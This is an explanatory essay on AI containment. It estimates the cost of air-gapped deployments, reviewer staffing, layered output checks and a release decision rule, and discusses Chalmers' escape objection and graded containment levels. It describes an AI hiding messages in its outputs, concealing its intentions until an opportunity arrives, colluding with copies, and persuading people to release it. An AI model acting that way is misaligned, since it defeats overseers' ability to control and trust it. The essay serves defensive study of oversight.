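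People are also giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a nearly tenfold rise in the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Longer tasks can suit isolation well if only the final result has to be released. A one-hour check of that result uses up an eighth of the time saved on an eight-hour job, but on a ten-minute job it takes six times as long as the AI saves.

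### Bringing people and data inside

Operators can put the people who need a system's answers on the same isolated network, so that not every answer has to be sent out. In June 2026, Palantir, a US data software company, began offering government agencies a system of this kind built on open models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies can run the models on their own disconnected computers and train them further on their own records. They keep the resulting weights and can continue to improve the models with feedback from daily work.

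An official working inside can ask the AI 13 questions in a row without anything leaving, so many releases become unnecessary. Some results still have to be released. If an AI inside a food-safety agency traces an outbreak to one factory, the agency has to tell the factory, the shops and the public. The official could read a hundred pages of analysis and write a one-page recall notice in their own words. That would remove most messages hidden in the AI's phrasing, but the notice would still name the wrong factory if the AI had.

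The trained weights should stay inside the isolated system, since a model can memorize the records it learned from, but new data, software repairs and better models have to come in. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, called relying on a single AI model a mistake, because the leading model changes every month or even every week. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that about 90% of the move to other companies' models was complete. A disconnected network can slow such changes, because staff have to bring in and test each replacement.

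An anonymous US official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform with different models. But the official blamed missing connections, since users couldn't build agents or give the AI access to their inboxes. A disconnected network that included the inbox could restore some of that speed.

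Putting more inside the isolated network also gives the AI more to damage. If the engineer's company moved its live payment server there, a faulty patch could affect real payments without passing any release check. The company could avoid this by putting a copy of the server inside for testing and keeping the live one outside. Each person who works inside is also another channel through which the AI's outputs can leave.

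### How many reviewers does it take?

Suppose a filter flags about 109 of an AI's 10,000 daily outputs, as in the earlier example, and two reviewers each spend half an hour on every flagged one. Most checks at OpenSAFELY take less time than that. The work comes to

109 × 2 × 0.5 = 109 hours a day

That is enough for 14 full-time reviewers working eight hours each, or 19 if people can read carefully for only six.

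Many of these reviews wouldn't be worth doing. About 100 of the 109 flagged outputs are harmless, and clearing each one takes an hour of staff time. If an hour costs $60 and blocking a typical harmless output loses $10 of work, the company should leave most flagged outputs blocked. Reviewers could then spend their time on the valuable outputs, such as a patch worth $10,000.

Fourteen reviewers can do 112 hours of work a day, only three more than the AI's output currently requires. If that output doubles, 218 hours of work arrive each day, and the backlog grows by 106 hours daily. After ten working days, a newly flagged output waits about nine and a half working days for review. The engineer's patch, which loses $1,000 in value each day, would be worthless by then.

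The wait keeps growing until the company hires 14 more reviewers, asks the AI for less or changes the filter. The loose filter setting would flag only 36 outputs a day at the doubled volume, but it would let through four harmful outputs a day instead of one.

Software might take over part of the review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports on one attempt, which is meant to end "dysfunction" caused by outdated classification procedures, according to a Pentagon memo. Operators of an isolated AI should use a different model as the reviewer, because a copy of the isolated one could share its faults or cooperate with it.

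### Do two checks work better than one?

Two checks catch more harmful outputs than one only if an output has to pass both. The 14 reviewers don't provide this protection, because they read only what the filter has flagged. The filter has already released the 5% of harmful outputs that it missed. If the reviewers then wrongly approve 20% of the harmful outputs they read, the total miss rate is

5% + 95% × 20% = 24%

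The reviewers make the system more useful by rescuing harmless outputs, but they also let out some harmful ones that the filter had caught.

Suppose instead that the filter blocks everything it flags and the reviewers read the rest. A harmful output then leaves only if both checks miss it:

total miss rate = filter's miss rate × reviewers' miss rate on what the filter missed

If the filter's and the reviewers' errors are independent, 5% × 20% = 1% of harmful outputs get past both. If every harmful output that gets past the filter also gets past the reviewers, the share is 5%, and the review adds no protection. With ten harmful outputs a day, one would be released every ten days at 1% and every two days at 5%.

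This arrangement is expensive because the reviewers have to read about 9,900 outputs a day. If each takes an hour to review, the company would need more than 1,200 reviewers. It could afford to apply both checks to a small group of risky outputs, such as code for live systems. Reviewing 100 of those a day would take 13 people.

Operators can measure how often the filter and the reviewers miss the same harmful outputs. They could plant 1,000 harmful outputs, of which the filter would miss about 50, and give those 50 to the reviewers. If the reviewers approved 10, the total miss rate would be 1% and the errors would look independent. If they approved 40, the total miss rate would be 4%.

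Babcock and colleagues recommend combining containment methods from different categories, since similar methods tend to have similar weaknesses. For the patch, a converter could rename the variables to erase a customer record hidden in their names. A test run on made-up payments might reveal a crash, and a proof could rule out logins without a password. A second classifier trained on the same examples as the first would probably add much less.

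A computer's outputs need checking even when several layers of containment surround it. *The AGI Containment Problem* includes a diagram of a program running inside nested barriers, which an AI would normally have to break through one after another, but it could skip some of them by gaining control through its outputs. If the engineer installs a harmful patch on the live server, the number of barriers around the AI that wrote it doesn't matter.

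Babcock and colleagues also want an alarm that lets developers shut the AI down when it tries to break its limits. Suppose each harmful output has a 1% chance of passing every check. An AI that can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If operators stop it after the first blocked attempt, its chance is 1%. Most flags are false alarms, so operators can't stop the AI after every one, and somebody has to judge quickly which ones look deliberate.

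### A rule for release

Operators can compare three choices for each output, which are releasing it immediately, reviewing it first and keeping it inside. Suppose a harmful output has no benefits. The expected values are:

release now = (1 − p)B − pH

review first = (1 − p)(1 − r)(B − D) − pmH − C

keep inside = 0

Here p is the chance that the output is harmful, B is the benefit of a good one and H is the damage from a harmful one. A review takes C in staff time and adds D in delay. It wrongly rejects a share r of good outputs and misses a share m of harmful ones. The rule is to choose the option with the highest value.

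For the patch, let B be $10,000, D $2,000 and C $1,500, with r at 10%, m at 20% and p at 1%:

| Damage if harmful | Release now | Review first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $8,900 | $5,428 | Release now |
| $1 million | −$100 | $3,628 | Review first |
| $10 million | −$90,100 | −$14,372 | Keep inside |

A company can use its own records to estimate some of these numbers, including the cost of reviews, the delay and the value of earlier patches. It can estimate r by having experts recheck a sample of rejected outputs.

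Nobody can yet estimate p well for an AI that may be hiding its intentions. A clean record is weak evidence, since such an AI could behave well until it had a valuable opportunity. The choice can depend heavily on p. If p were 0.1% instead of 1%, reviewing the patch in the last row would be worth about $3,700, so the company should no longer keep the patch inside without reviewing it.

The miss rate m is also uncertain, because planted examples may be easier to catch than the AI's best attempt. The overlap between checks is uncertain too. H is hardest to estimate for new discoveries, where it depends on who else would find the same thing and how soon.

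Averages can mislead when the worst-case loss is very large. A company that would go bankrupt after a $50 million loss can't offset it with the benefits of many good patches. Much of the damage may also fall on customers who had no say in the decision, so H has to include their losses. If an output could do damage that no one could repair or compensate for, operators need a fixed prohibition or much stronger evidence of safety, whatever the expected benefit.

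### Is a sealed AI impossible, pointless or just too expensive?

The philosopher David Chalmers objected that a perfectly sealed AI would be impossible or pointless, and his objection applies even to an AI that people only watch. If the AI knows enough about human psychology, it can behave in ways that will persuade them to release it. Operators would therefore have to keep information about people from reaching it. Chalmers thought that a system far more intelligent than humans would almost certainly escape if it wanted to.

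He still thought imperfect isolation was useful for earlier systems, because operators could study them for a time before giving them more access. His objection rules out getting useful results from a perfectly isolated system, but it doesn't settle how much harm a limited release can do. The engineer benefits from learning which module contains a fault, and her company can think through what happens if the answer is wrong.

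The commercial objection is that a company with strict limits will lose to competitors without them. *The AGI Containment Problem* accepts that allowing only a few multiple-choice answers would "severely hamper" an AI's usefulness, and that even an air gap significantly burdens developers.

Babcock and colleagues respond by dividing containment into three levels. Light containment, such as a software sandbox or a firewall, takes about as much effort as adding a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the work but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude, so they expect responsible developers to accept it. One example is preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment severely limits the AI, and they expect competing developers to refuse it. Each level includes the layers of the one below, so a team can add protection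 as its model becomes more capable.

By that standard, the two-day, $1,500 review of the engineer's patch is medium containment, since it leaves $6,500 of a $10,000 benefit. The official needed four hours instead of 20 minutes, a loss closer to that of heavy containment.

The case for partial containment is strongest when failures are limited and people can repair the damage. For example, cutting harmful patches from ten a day to one every two days is a large improvement. The case is weakest for an AI that understands every check better than its operators do and needs to succeed only once. *On Controllability of AI* calls limits on what such a system can do temporary at best. Babcock and colleagues agree, and want containment only until researchers develop AI systems that are safe without it.

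The commercial objection is strongest for agents that run live systems, where a competitor's product could act in seconds while an isolated one waited for approval. It is weaker for reports, proofs and patches, which people often check before using anyway. It hardly applies to customers who require isolation, such as the agencies Palantir hopes to supply. For other customers, a law requiring the same checks of every supplier would remove much of the disadvantage, though only against competitors it could be enforced against.
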